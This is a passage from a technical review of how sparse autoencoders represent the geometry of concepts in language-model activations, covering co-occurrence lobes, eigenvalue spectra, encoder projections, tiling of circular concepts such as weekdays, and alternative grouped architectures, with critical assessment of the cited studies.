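Different outcomes would support different conclusions:

| MST weight of reconstructions | MST overlap with activations | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Close to that of the activations | As high as between template halves | The SAE preserved the main distances and neighbours |
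| Clearly lower | As high as between template halves | The clusters moved closer together but kept their neighbours |
| Close to that of the activations | Clearly lower | The neighbours changed while the total spread stayed about the same |
| Clearly lower | Clearly lower | The SAE lost some of the differences between months |

To test whether separating clusters improves reconstruction, researchers should compare the error of the original codes with the error after moving the codes in three ways. The first separates the clusters in directions that don't affect the decoder's output. The second corrects each cluster's average error while keeping the distances between clusters as constant as possible. The third multiplies all the codes by one constant. Researchers should choose the size of each move on one half of the tokens and measure the error on the other half, keeping the number of active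 latents the same before and after the move.

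## The arrangement of the autoencoder's learned directions

Researchers can also study an SAE without choosing any words, by treating its decoder directions as a cloud with one point for each latent. Each latent counts equally, however often it fires, so the cloud's shape may differ from that of the activations. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) examined such clouds at three scales, using published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They found that latents that fire in the same documents tend to have similar decoder directions, and that the cloud is much wider along some directions than others. Both findings seem sound as descriptions of these SAEs, but it is less clear whether they describe the language model, because SAE training might produce similar patterns.

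At the smallest scale, Li and colleagues looked for parallelograms. If a single direction leads from a country to its capital, then Vienna minus Austria should roughly equal Bern minus Switzerland. They grouped the differences between decoder directions and found mostly noise. They then examined the model's own activations, where the main component of the differences at layer 0 reflected word length. Using linear discriminant analysis to remove such distractor directions made the parallelograms much clearer. However, that method chooses directions that separate the known relations in the word pairs, so some improvement is guaranteed unless the test uses new pairs. The clearer parallelograms were in activations, so it remains unclear whether decoder directions form them.

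### From co-occurrence to lobes

At the middle scale, the researchers asked whether latents that fire in the same documents also point in similar directions. They used one layer-12 SAE with about 16,000 latents, an average of 41 of which are active on each token.

1. Take up to 1,024 tokens from each of 50,000 documents in The Pile, a large and varied text collection, and cut them into blocks of 256 tokens.
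2. For each block, list the latents that fire with a strength above 1.
3. For every pair of latents, count the blocks in which both fire.
4. Convert the counts into an affinity, a score for how strongly two latents go together.
5. Use spectral clustering to divide the latents into a chosen number of groups.

None of these steps uses the decoder directions, so the procedure does not force the groups to match the directions. Li and colleagues call the groups lobes, by analogy with the brain. Because the blocks are long, two latents can co-occur often without ever firing on the same token.

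The study compared five affinity scores. In the table, $n_i$ is the number of blocks in which latent $i$ fires, $n_{ij}$ is the number in which latents $i$ and $j$ both fire, and $N$ is the total number of blocks. The examples assume 1,000 blocks. In pair A, each latent fires in 20 blocks, and both fire in 10. In pair B, each fires in 600, and both fire in 360, the number expected by chance. In pair C, one latent fires in 600 blocks, and the other fires in 20 of those and in no others.

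| Score | Formula | A: rare, related | B: common, unrelated | C: rare within common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple matching | $(N-n_i-n_j+2n_{ij})/N$ | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Jaccard | $n_{ij}/(n_i+n_j-n_{ij})$ | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Dice | $2n_{ij}/(n_i+n_j)$ | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Overlap | $n_{ij}/\min(n_i,n_j)$ | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Phi | $\dfrac{Nn_{ij}-n_in_j}{\sqrt{n_in_j(N-n_i)(N-n_j)}}$ | 0.49 | 0 | 0.12 |

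Jaccard, Dice and overlap all give the unrelated pair B a higher score than the related pair A. Simple matching avoids this, but it would give 0.96 to two rare latents that never fire together. Phi is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, so it is zero when two latents fire together only as often as chance predicts. It is still low for pair C because latents with very different firing rates cannot be highly correlated. Groups based on phi may therefore partly reflect how often latents fire.

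Spectral clustering treats the latents as nodes in a graph and the affinities $A_{ij}$ as the strengths of the links. It computes

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix containing each latent's total affinity. The eigenvectors of $L$ with the $k$ smallest eigenvalues give every latent $k$ coordinates, and strongly linked latents get similar ones. A simpler algorithm, k-means, then divides the latents into $k$ groups in these coordinates. It always returns the number of groups requested, so the existence of exactly two or three lobes is a choice and not a finding.

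To label the lobes, Li and colleagues ran 10,000 documents through the model and recorded which lobe had the largest share of its latents firing in each block. With two lobes, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. Adding a third lobe mainly split the English lobe into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers. All five affinity scores produced a lobe for code and mathematics.

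### Do the lobes match positions?

The researchers ran two tests comparing the lobes with the decoder directions. First, they clustered the latents again by the cosine similarity of their directions and used adjusted mutual information to measure how well the two groupings agreed. This score is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Second, they trained a logistic regression on 80% of the latents to predict a latent's lobe from its direction, and tested it on the rest. Phi gave the best match in both tests.

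The researchers estimated chance by shuffling the labels in the first test and by replacing the decoder directions with random ones in the second. The real results were 954 and 74 standard deviations above chance. This rules out coincidence, but the number of standard deviations is a poor measure of how strong the match is. For two equal lobes among 16,384 latents, the shuffled scores would have a standard deviation of only about 0.00006, so a result 954 standard deviations above them could be an adjusted mutual information of just 0.06.

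Individual latents with similar directions also had higher phi coefficients, so the match does not depend entirely on the clustering. This relationship was clearer at layer 12 than at layer 0. In a smaller example, *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) found that decoder directions for informal language in several languages were much more similar to one another than randomly chosen directions were, which had an average cosine similarity of about 0.001.

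Firing frequency could explain part of the match. In another layer-12 SAE, Li and colleagues found that the latents' alignment with the leading principal components of the activations varied with how often they fired. Since phi also depends on firing frequency, a fairer baseline would shuffle labels only among latents with similar firing rates.

### The shape of the whole dictionary

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues measured the cloud's variance along each principal component, given by the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix. The eigenvalues fell roughly as a power law, $\lambda_k \propto k^{s}$, where $k$ is the rank of the eigenvalue and $s$ is the slope on logarithmic axes. If the directions were random, the largest eigenvalues would be nearly equal. The last column of the table gives the drop in eigenvalue that each slope implies.

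| Decoder directions | Slope over the first 100 eigenvalues | 100th eigenvalue as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | −0.24 | 33% |
| Layer 12 | −0.47 | 11% |
| Layer 24 | −0.25 | 32% |
| Random, same number and width | not a power law | about 90% |

The researchers suggest that the middle layers may act as a bottleneck that compresses information into fewer directions. The measurement doesn't establish this, because it counts every latent equally, regardless of how much each contributes to the activations.

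Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the analysis on three TopK SAEs that they trained on an early layer of the same model. With about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents, the slopes were between −0.54 and −0.72, and slightly gentler for the largest dictionary. The uneven shape is therefore not unique to one SAE. Their conclusion that a small number of directions captures most of the variance seems too strong, because if these slopes held across all 2,304 dimensions, the leading tenth of directions would capture only a third to a half of the variance.

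These slopes come from an early layer, yet they are steeper than the −0.47 that Li and colleagues found at layer 12. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that middle layers have the steepest slopes. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) warns that slopes depend on which eigenvalues the fit includes, so only slopes fitted over the same range are comparable.

A power law is also weak evidence of learning. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) describes earlier work in which networks with random features had roughly the same exponent as their input. The activations probably don't fully explain the decoder directions' power law, because Li and colleagues report a much steeper decline for decoder directions than for activations. But SAE training could have caused this difference.

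The paper also measures clustering entropy, defined as $H_{\text{Gauss}} - H$. $H$ is the entropy of the cloud, estimated from distances between near neighbours, and $H_{\text{Gauss}}$ is the entropy of a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance. A larger difference means the cloud is more clustered than its covariance accounts for. The paper plots this measure by layer but interprets it inconsistently. It describes the middle layers as strongly clustered but also says their clustering entropy is lower, which by this definition would mean less clustering.

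The printed formula for $H_{\text{Gauss}}$ adds $\sum_i \log\lambda_i$, but the entropy of a Gaussian contains only half that sum. If the calculation used the printed formula, the size of the error would vary between layers. We therefore can't tell from these results which layers are most clustered. Applying the same neighbour-based estimate to simulated Gaussian points would avoid the formula.

### Why latents that occur together might lie together

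The simplest form of the superposition hypothesis doesn't predict lobes, because it favours directions that are all nearly perpendicular. Mendel (2024), in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, argues that this leaves out important structure in the activation space. If someone knew what every feature meant and when it fired, they could rebuild the space by giving the features random, nearly perpendicular directions. The new space would contain the same features, but the weekdays would no longer lie in order around a circle, and related features would no longer be neighbours. Mendel suggests that accounting for these patterns may require explaining each one separately, extending the theory of superposition, or replacing it.

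Commenters on the post objected that the correlations between features already determine the arrangement. The inner products between directions do determine it, but correlations in firing don't. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that similarity in direction and similarity in firing can vary independently, even in SAEs that reconstruct perfectly. For example, two latents could share a direction but never fire together, because one handles weak values and the other strong ones. Two perpendicular latents could also always fire together. The match that Li and colleagues found therefore needs an explanation.

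*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had already observed that correlated features sometimes merge, but described a full theory of such cases as far off. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, provide a large part of the explanation. They trained small networks to compress lists of the words in passages from Wikipedia. Each list records which of 10,000 common words appear in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The network compresses it to $m$ numbers and then reconstructs it. The output for word $i$ is

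$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i}\langle w_i,w_j\rangle f_j + b_i\Big)$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if the word is present and 0 otherwise, $w_i$ is its direction and $b_i$ is a bias. The sum is the interference from other words.

This interference can be useful. Suppose the direction for "Christmas" has a squared length of 0.6, its inner product with the direction for "December" is 0.3, and the bias on its output is −0.3. If only "Christmas" appears, its output is 0.3. If "December" also appears, the output rises to 0.6, closer to the correct value of 1. If only "December" appears, the bias cancels the interference and the output for "Christmas" is zero. Giving similar directions to words that occur together therefore lets each help to reconstruct the other.

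Sharing directions among words also requires smaller weights. Representing all 10,000 words separately requires directions of length close to 1, so the squared weights add up to about 10,000. Projecting the words onto $m$ shared directions requires a total of only $m$. Tight compression and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, should therefore both favour the shared solution. Prieto and colleagues found clear groups of related words at $m=200$ and weaker ones at $m=800$, but adding weight decay at $m=800$ made the groups clear again. These comparisons rely on UMAP plots, which are a poor guide to how far apart the groups are.

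The months formed a circle in the same kind of network, and a linear decoder recovered them with an $R^2$ of 0.98. The two mechanisms can work together. In 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles", the rest of the passage improved the word's reconstruction, while the ReLU suppressed false positives in similar passages without it.

The result fits the lobes well. Both studies measure co-occurrence over passages, and the best predictor of the lobes was phi, a correlation. However, the network is much simpler than a language model, and useful interference doesn't explain every word. In one network with $m=800$, a linear decoder could recover only the 522 most frequent words well, while 4,073 others needed the ReLU. The arrangement also depends on $m$. In an artificial example with twelve features correlated in a circle, the directions formed a circle when $m$ was below 6 but opposite pairs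 when $m$ was between 6 and 10.

Some structure appears without any correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to give the relative position of two US cities, such as north-west, and showed it each pair only once. The network arranged the cities like a map, and a linear readout predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an $R^2$ of 0.98. With only the directions for these coordinates kept, accuracy was 93%, compared with 98% for the full network. Removing those directions reduced it to 22%. This arrangement exists because the task uses it. A broad division between code and English looks more like the result of co-occurrence, but the order of the weekdays could come from co-occurrence, from the task, or from both.

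### Does the pattern come from the model or the SAE?

SAE training could also bring co-occurring latents together. Suppose the model has a direction $g$ that is active throughout code. An SAE could give $g$ its own latent, which would use up one of the few active latents on every code token. Alternatively, it could mix some of $g$ into the direction of every latent for code:

$$d_i = \sqrt{1-a^2}\,u_i + a\,g$$

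If the specific parts $u_i$ are orthogonal to one another and to $g$, any two of these directions have a cosine similarity of $a^2$. With $a=0.4$, the similarity is 0.16, even though the features specific to each latent are unrelated. The lobe would reflect a real feature of the model, but the similarity between its members would come from how the SAE economizes on latents.

An SAE can also divide one feature or a curved concept among several latents. These latents may rarely fire on the same token but still fire in the same documents. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) grouped similar decoder directions in SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The typical group contained about twice as many latents as dimensions needed to explain 80% of its variance.

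If SAE training affects the arrangement, the arrangement should change with the size of the dictionary, and some evidence suggests that it does. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared the latents that best detected words beginning with "a" or with pairs of letters such as "ac". Their median cosine similarity was 0.14 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents but only 0.008 in one of 131,072. The larger SAE also allowed twice as many active latents, so size may not be the only cause. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), however, compared latents from two small GPT-2 dictionaries, one twice the size of the other, and found that similarity in direction closely tracked similarity in firing for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5 ($R^2$ of 0.87). The link between firing and direction may therefore be fairly stable even if the closeness of particular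 latents changes with dictionary size.

SAEs trained on an untrained model provide a more direct test. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, used a pair of published SAE sets from EleutherAI, a research organisation. One set was trained on SmolLM2-135M and the other on a copy of the model with random weights, using the same method, data and ten layers. For each latent, they computed its leverage:

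$$h_i = d_i^{\top}\big(W_{\mathrm{dec}}W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\top}\big)^{-1}d_i$$

Leverage is high when few other latents cover the same direction. The leverages always add up to the number of dimensions $d$, so the useful question is how evenly the latents share them. With $n$ latents, the paper measures this by

$$R = \frac{d}{n(n-d)}\left(\sum_i \frac{1}{h_i} - n\right)$$

which is 1 when all leverages are equal and higher when they are uneven.

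| Directions | $R$ |
|---|---|
| Random directions | 1.0000–1.0005 |
| SAEs trained on the random copy of SmolLM2-135M | 1.0038–1.0065 |
| SAEs trained on SmolLM2-135M | 1.0105 or higher |
| All 40 published matrices | 1.0055–1.2018 |

The 40 matrices include 24 SAE dictionaries, some from the recent Qwen-Scope suite, and 16 weight matrices from another model. Borobia and colleagues conclude that the unevenness reflects what the model learned. For SmolLM2 this is mostly convincing, since the trained model gave a higher value than the random copy at all ten layers. But the directions learned by the random copy's SAEs were also less even than random directions. At the layer with the smallest effect, SAE training alone could account for up to about 60% of the amount by which the trained model's value exceeds 1.

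Dictionary size had little effect on $R$, which was 1.067, 1.075 and 1.073 for Pythia-160M dictionaries with about 5, 43 and 85 times as many latents as dimensions. Layer depth had a larger effect. In the three Qwen suites, the least even layers were the middle ones, where Li and colleagues found steep slopes. The other two sets of matrices that covered several layers did not follow this pattern.

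However, leverage can't show whether the lobes come from the model. If a dictionary consists of ten copies of the same set of perpendicular directions, every latent has nine exact duplicates, yet all leverages are equal and $R$ is exactly 1. Stretching the whole cloud along some directions doesn't change the leverages either, so $R$ provides little information about the power law. The experiment supports the general claim that a trained model affects its SAE's dictionary, but it doesn't test either of the main patterns Li and colleagues found.

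Good SAE performance doesn't settle the matter either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) forced every decoder direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, and the SAEs were still competitive on several evaluations. Those dictionaries could still contain lobes. At the limit of 0.8, the learned part of each direction has a length of 0.6, so two latents with the same learned part could have a cosine similarity of about 0.36. If the lobes turned out to be much weaker in these dictionaries, that would show that an SAE doesn't need them to perform well. Readable latents are not enough evidence either, since *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that such metrics fail to separate trained models from random ones.

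The evidence for the lobes still comes from one SAE with one random seed, and published replications appear to cover only the power law. The SmolLM2 pair would allow a direct test, by building lobes from each set of SAEs and comparing how well they predict decoder directions. The random copy might also have lobes, because attention in an untrained transformer spreads fairly evenly over earlier tokens, so each activation includes something like an average of its context. Tokens in code would then share a component before the model had learned anything. If lobes were equally strong in both sets, they would mostly reflect which tokens appear together. If they were much stronger for the trained model and persisted across seeds and dictionary sizes, that would be good evidence that the model's own training produced them, even if individual latents differed between seeds.

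## How the autoencoder's assumptions shape concept geometry

An SAE can reproduce activations accurately and still make the arrangement of concepts hard to find in its latents. A reconstruction is a sum over active latents, and many combinations can give the same sum. The type of encoder partly determines which combination an SAE learns, so switching from ReLU to TopK can change the apparent geometry of a concept even though the language model stays the same.

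### Encoders as projections

An SAE encoder starts with a linear map, $v = W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b$. Hindupur and colleagues point out that the next step is usually a projection, which replaces $v$ with the nearest vector in a set $S$ of permitted codes:

$$z=\Pi_S(v)=\arg\min_{\pi\in S}\lVert \pi-v\rVert_2^2$$

For a ReLU SAE, $S$ contains every vector without negative entries. For TopK, the vector must also have at most $k$ non-zero entries. JumpReLU combines two projections:

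$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(v-\theta)+\theta\odot H(v-\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the vector of thresholds, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $H$ turns positive entries into 1 and all others into 0. Applying $H$ is the same as shifting the vector slightly and projecting it onto the corners of the cube, $\{0,1\}^n$.

If $v=(3, 1, -2, 0.5)$, ReLU gives $(3, 1, 0, 0.5)$ and TopK with $k=1$ gives $(3, 0, 0, 0)$. JumpReLU with all thresholds at 0.8 gives $(3, 1, 0, 0)$.

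The type of projection an autoencoder uses limits the shape of a latent's receptive field, the region of activation space where the latent fires. Training changes the weights but not the type of projection.

| Encoder | Receptive field of one latent | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | one side of a flat boundary | those that a flat boundary can separate from the rest |
| TopK | a union of pyramid-shaped regions | those that differ in direction and have equal dimension |

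A TopK latent fires only if it scores higher than most other latents. With $k=1$ and no biases, doubling an activation doubles every entry of $v$, so the same entry remains the highest. Two concepts that lie in the same direction but at different distances from the origin therefore activate the same latent.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, work out when ReLU latents can isolate a concept. Their conditions use the convex hull of a set of points, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them. One latent is enough if the hull of the concept's points does not touch the hull of all other points. A group of latents that must all fire together is enough if the concept's hull contains no other points.

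Suppose the weekdays form seven tight clusters around a circle in a plane, with another concept in the middle. One latent can isolate Monday, because a straight line can separate it from the other clusters. No single latent can isolate the middle cluster, but several together can enclose it. Neither approach can isolate the whole ring from the middle, because the ring's convex hull includes the middle. Even where a separation is possible, training may not find weights that achieve it.

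### Tests of separability and dimension

Hindupur and colleagues first trained SAEs on clusters in two dimensions. Flat boundaries could separate the clusters far from the origin but not those near it. The researchers scored each latent by F1, which is 1 if the latent fires on all of a cluster's points and no others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a far cluster but never above 0.5 on a near one. TopK latents did somewhat poorly on both, though the best one isolated the far cluster quite well.

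Several latents could isolate a cluster together even if each has a low F1 on its own. But with both the ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders, the codes for three of the clusters had such high cosine similarity to one another that spectral clustering merged them, so in this case the blurring affected the whole code.

The second experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with similar total variance but 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK used the same number of latents for each cluster and explained 80% of the variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension. For the six-dimensional cluster, this happened at $k=8$. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for clusters with more dimensions and reached 80% for nearly all of them across the settings tested.

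Each point in these experiments belonged to one cluster, so all $k$ latents were available for a single concept. An activation in a language model contains many concepts at once, and a TopK SAE limits only the total number of active latents per token, so the concepts share the $k$ latents. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only mutually exclusive concepts. Their argument that different encoders favour different shapes seems sound, but the sizes of these effects may not carry over to language models.

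### Capturing a curved concept

Bhalla and colleagues ask what it would mean for an SAE to represent a whole curve or surface, which they call a manifold. Suppose a concept $\mathcal{M}$ lies in a subspace of $k_{\mathcal{M}}$ dimensions. By their definition, an SAE captures it at precision $\varepsilon$ if there is one fixed group $S^*$ of at most $k_{\mathcal{M}}$ latents such that

$$\Big\lVert x_m-\sum_{i\in S^*} z_i(x_m)\,d_i\Big\rVert\le\varepsilon \quad\text{for every } x_m\in\mathcal{M}$$

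The same few latents must reproduce every value of the concept. A circle has one degree of freedom but lies in a plane, so $k_{\mathcal{M}}=2$.

The paper proves that capture follows from three conditions:

- Some $k$ decoder directions span exactly the concept's subspace.
- The absolute cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary is below $1/(2k-1)$.
- The reconstruction error is at most $\lambda$.

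The precision of the capture is then proportional to $\lambda$. However, the proof replaces the trained encoder with matching pursuit, an algorithm that adds latents one at a time and can give them negative values. Ordinary SAE latents cannot be negative, and two non-negative latents at right angles can reproduce only a quarter of a circle centred on the origin. Reproducing the whole circle takes at least three latents in its plane, two of which must have an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.5. This violates the second condition, which for a circle requires a value below 1/3. A constant offset could keep two latents positive around the whole circle, but SAE training does not guarantee one. The theorem therefore shows what a dictionary makes possible more than what a trained SAE does.

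The alternative to capture is tiling, in which different latents cover different parts of the concept. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms. In shattering, the parts barely overlap, so one latent replaces another as the concept's value changes. In dilution, several partly redundant latents fire at each value, and the set changes gradually as the value changes.

The paper tests this on artificial data with 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and helices, in 128 dimensions. Each data point was the sum of four shapes, and the SAEs had 512 latents with $k$ between 3 and 25. At low $k$, the SAEs split the shapes across unrelated latents. At high $k$, many redundant latents fired at each point. The paper reports that the SAEs captured the shapes best near $k=4$, but four shapes need about ten dimensions on average, so four active latents cannot fully span them. Statistics of which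 latents fire together separated the shapes most cleanly at $k$ between about 8 and 16, which is closer to those ten dimensions.

Concepts in Llama 3.1 8B took more latents than they had dimensions, so the researchers conclude that current SAEs dilute them. Their evidence is an average over concepts and SAE types, so it could hide a few concepts that some SAEs captured.

Tiling is more directly visible in the weekday activations. The researchers sampled points around these activations, encoded them and coloured each point by its strongest latent. Different days had different strongest latents. The TopK SAE divided the space by angle, while the SAE with an $\ell_1$ penalty divided it with flat boundaries, as the projection account predicts.

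### Why training favours tiling

An $\ell_1$ penalty encourages an SAE to learn more latents than reconstruction requires. Suppose two latents with perpendicular directions span the plane of a circle of radius 1. To reconstruct the point on the circle halfway between them, each latent needs a value of 0.71, for an $\ell_1$ total of 1.41. A third latent pointing at that point would need a value of only 1. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that adding such a direction lowers the average loss when a concept's activations are spread evenly over a sphere. The proof does not apply to TopK SAEs, which have no $\ell_1$ penalty.

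A limit on active latents can also force tiling. The same paper shows that if only $k$ latents can fire for a concept with $d_i > k$ dimensions, the number of latents needed grows at least as fast as

$$\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d_i-k)/k}$$

where $t$ is the length of the activations and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. If one non-negative latent at a time has to cover a circle, keeping the error within 10% of the radius takes 32 latents, and keeping it within 5% takes 63. Once two signed latents can fire together, two are enough.

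*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on a circle and found that covering the circle with more latents slightly reduced the total loss. According to the paper, an SAE may therefore use latents this way instead of using them to represent rarer features. A larger dictionary could then divide familiar concepts more finely without adding many new ones.

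### A circle of weekdays

Suppose seven weekday activations lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. Each of the following SAEs can reconstruct them perfectly:

- **Capture:** two perpendicular latents act as coordinates, with an offset that keeps them positive.
- **One day each:** seven latents each fire on a single day.
- **Two days each:** seven latents each fire on two neighbouring days, so every day has two active latents and shares one with each neighbour.
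- **Three days each:** seven latents each fire on three neighbouring days, so neighbours share two of their three active latents.

The table gives the distances between codes, with the tiling codes scaled to length 1.

| Distance between | Activations | Capture | One day each | Two days each | Three days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Monday and Wednesday | 1.56 | 1.56 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.15 |
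| Monday and Thursday | 1.95 | 1.95 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

When each latent covers two adjacent days, Monday is still closest to its neighbours, but Wednesday and Thursday are equally far from it because neither shares a latent with it. A minimum spanning tree (MST) over these codes would link only neighbouring days, so MST overlap could be high even though the larger distances have become equal. RSA with Spearman's correlation would be 0.87. With three days per latent, the distances are in the correct order and RSA is 1, but Thursday is only 1.7 times as far from Monday as Tuesday is, compared with 2.2 times in the activations.

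Redundant latents cause a different distortion. Suppose each day has $r$ interchangeable latents with the same decoder direction, and the sentence determines which one fires. Two Monday tokens can then be 1.41 apart in code space, as far apart as a Monday and a Tuesday. The day centroids, averaged over tokens, are $\sqrt{2/r}$ apart. With four latents per day, the distances between centroids and the MST weight are half what they are with one, although the reconstructions are the same. Redundancy alone can therefore lower the MST weight for codes.

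One latent per day might still be a reasonable description if the weekdays are seven separate states, as Gupta and colleagues argue. They note that a concept with only seven values may be especially likely to look discrete. If the days are separate states, tiling loses their order but doesn't break up a continuous variable. The loss would be greater for temperature or age, which are continuous.

### Is the geometry still in the code?

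Bhalla and colleagues claim that a good SAE must preserve geometry. Even with perfect reconstruction, this holds only if "preserve" means that the geometry is recoverable. The decoder maps all four weekday codes back to the same circle, even though no single latent shows the circle.

Ordinary distances between codes are less reliable than distances between reconstructions. Codes that are very close must have close reconstructions, because the decoder can stretch a difference only by a limited factor, but distant codes can decode to nearly the same point. Correcting for this requires taking into account the overlaps between decoder directions, which in effect means comparing the reconstructions.

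Those overlaps can be substantial. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, separate the squared length of a reconstruction into contributions from single latents and from pairs. For decoder directions of length 1, and leaving out any constant offset, this is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat x\rVert^2=\sum_i\mathbb{E}[z_i^2]+2\sum_{i<j}(d_i^{\top}d_j)\,\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]$$

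They call $(d_i^{\top}d_j)\,\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]$ the effective interference between two latents. It depends on how much the directions $d_i$ and $d_j$ overlap, and on how often and how strongly the latents fire together.

Four types of SAE were trained on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents and about 40 active per token. In the versions with separate encoder and decoder weights, the positive and negative pair terms had a combined size of roughly 40–50% of the squared length of the reconstructions. They partly cancelled, adding a net 15–25%, so the average squared length of a code was about 75–85% of that of its reconstruction. Treating the latents as perpendicular axes therefore leaves out a large part of the calculation. This does not prove that code distances are distorted, because if the share were the same for every token, only the scale would change.

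Effective interference only counts latents that fire on the same token, so it can also miss overlaps that matter for tiling. With one latent per weekday, the directions for Monday and Tuesday have a cosine similarity of 0.62, but their interference is zero because they never fire together. This overlap reduces the distance between Monday and Tuesday in the reconstructions to 0.87, from the 1.41 it would be if the directions were orthogonal.

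The same experiments show that the encoder affects how decoder directions are arranged. When Costa and Tolooshams gave the encoder and decoder the same weights and removed the bias, pairs of latents that often fired strongly together had nearly perpendicular directions. Adding a bias, letting the encoder weights vary in length, or separating the two sets of weights allowed more of these pairs to point in similar directions. Li and colleagues' finding that latents active in the same documents have similar directions may therefore depend partly on the SAE's design.

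### Analysing groups of latents

One remedy is to keep the SAE and look for latents that represent a concept together. Bhalla and colleagues record whether each latent is on ($s_i=1$) or off ($s_i=-1$) and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

The $h_i$ terms account for how often each latent fires. After controlling for all the other latents, $J_{ij}$ is positive if two latents tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. A group of latents with strong links of either sign may belong to one concept. Mostly positive links in a small group suggest capture, mostly negative links in a large group suggest shattering, and a mixture suggests dilution.

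The method recovered groups of latents for temperature, colours and political bias in one SAE for Llama 3.1 8B. It also found a group related to measurement error and uncertainty in scientific text, which the researchers had not looked for. However, they describe such grouping as an unreliable workaround, because many latents respond to more than one concept. Dilution is the hardest case for the method, and they think it best describes current SAEs.

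### Changing the architecture

Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE, an SAE that compares an activation $x$ with learned points $w_i$ instead of directions. It computes $-\lambda\lVert x-w_i\rVert^2$ for every point and projects the resulting vector onto the set of non-negative codes whose entries sum to 1. Nearby points get positive values, and the number of positive values can vary between inputs. In the two-dimensional test, SpaDE's best latents scored an F1 of 1 on both the near and the far cluster.

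SpaDE did much worse on a language model. Bhalla and colleagues report that it explained about 62% of the variance in Llama 3.1 8B's activations, compared with at least 84% for more common types of sparse autoencoder. They also prove that SpaDE's learned points cannot represent concepts separately when activations are sums of parts for different concepts. For example, suppose every activation contains a weekday part, which lies on a circle, and an unrelated part that is at right angles to it and has a length of at least 5. If each learned point lies within 0.1 of a complete activation, it must be at least 4.9 from the weekday circle.

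Another approach keeps directions but groups them into blocks. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) keep the $k$ blocks with the largest norms and let the latents within them take any value, including negative ones. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) gives the example of a whole colour circle switching on as one unit. In one version, the directions within a block are perpendicular and have length 1, so distances between codes within a block equal the distances between their reconstructions. If one block contained the weekday circle, its code would reproduce the "Capture" column of the table.

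On artificial sums of known shapes, the matching block explained 93% to 97% of each shape's variance on average, while a TopK SAE explained about 53%. Part of this gap may come from the scoring. If the SAE had to represent each shape with one latent, it could explain at most half the variance of an evenly covered circle. In an image model rather than a language model, Fel and colleagues also found that blocks describe activations more compactly than SAEs do.

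Training may split a concept across blocks even when one block has room for all of it. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) cites an analysis by Jerpelea and Ananthram in which this happened to artificial concepts, and some pairs of blocks held complementary parts of the same concept. The paper proposes using labelled objects in images to guide the grouping during training.

The clearest result for language models comes from the subspace-aware SAE, or SASA, which also selects groups of directions. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, its developers chose 77 ordinary SAE latents and 8 SASA groups that responded to month names. The 12 main latents accounted for 28% of the SAE's activity on these words, and the 2 main groups accounted for 67% of SASA's. Within the largest group, the centroids for the twelve months formed a complete ring in calendar order. A group can contain several directions, so comparing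 2 groups with 12 latents exaggerates the difference in complexity. In GPT-2, with matched budgets, SASA had worse reconstructions but less absorption, which occurs when a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one covers the case.

Grouping latents mainly helps with distances between values of the same concept. If the weekdays occupy one block and the months another, the distance between a Monday code and a March code depends only on their lengths, even if the two blocks point in similar directions. The reconstructions are still needed to determine how whole concepts are arranged relative to one another.

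## Whether sparse autoencoders make models look more alike

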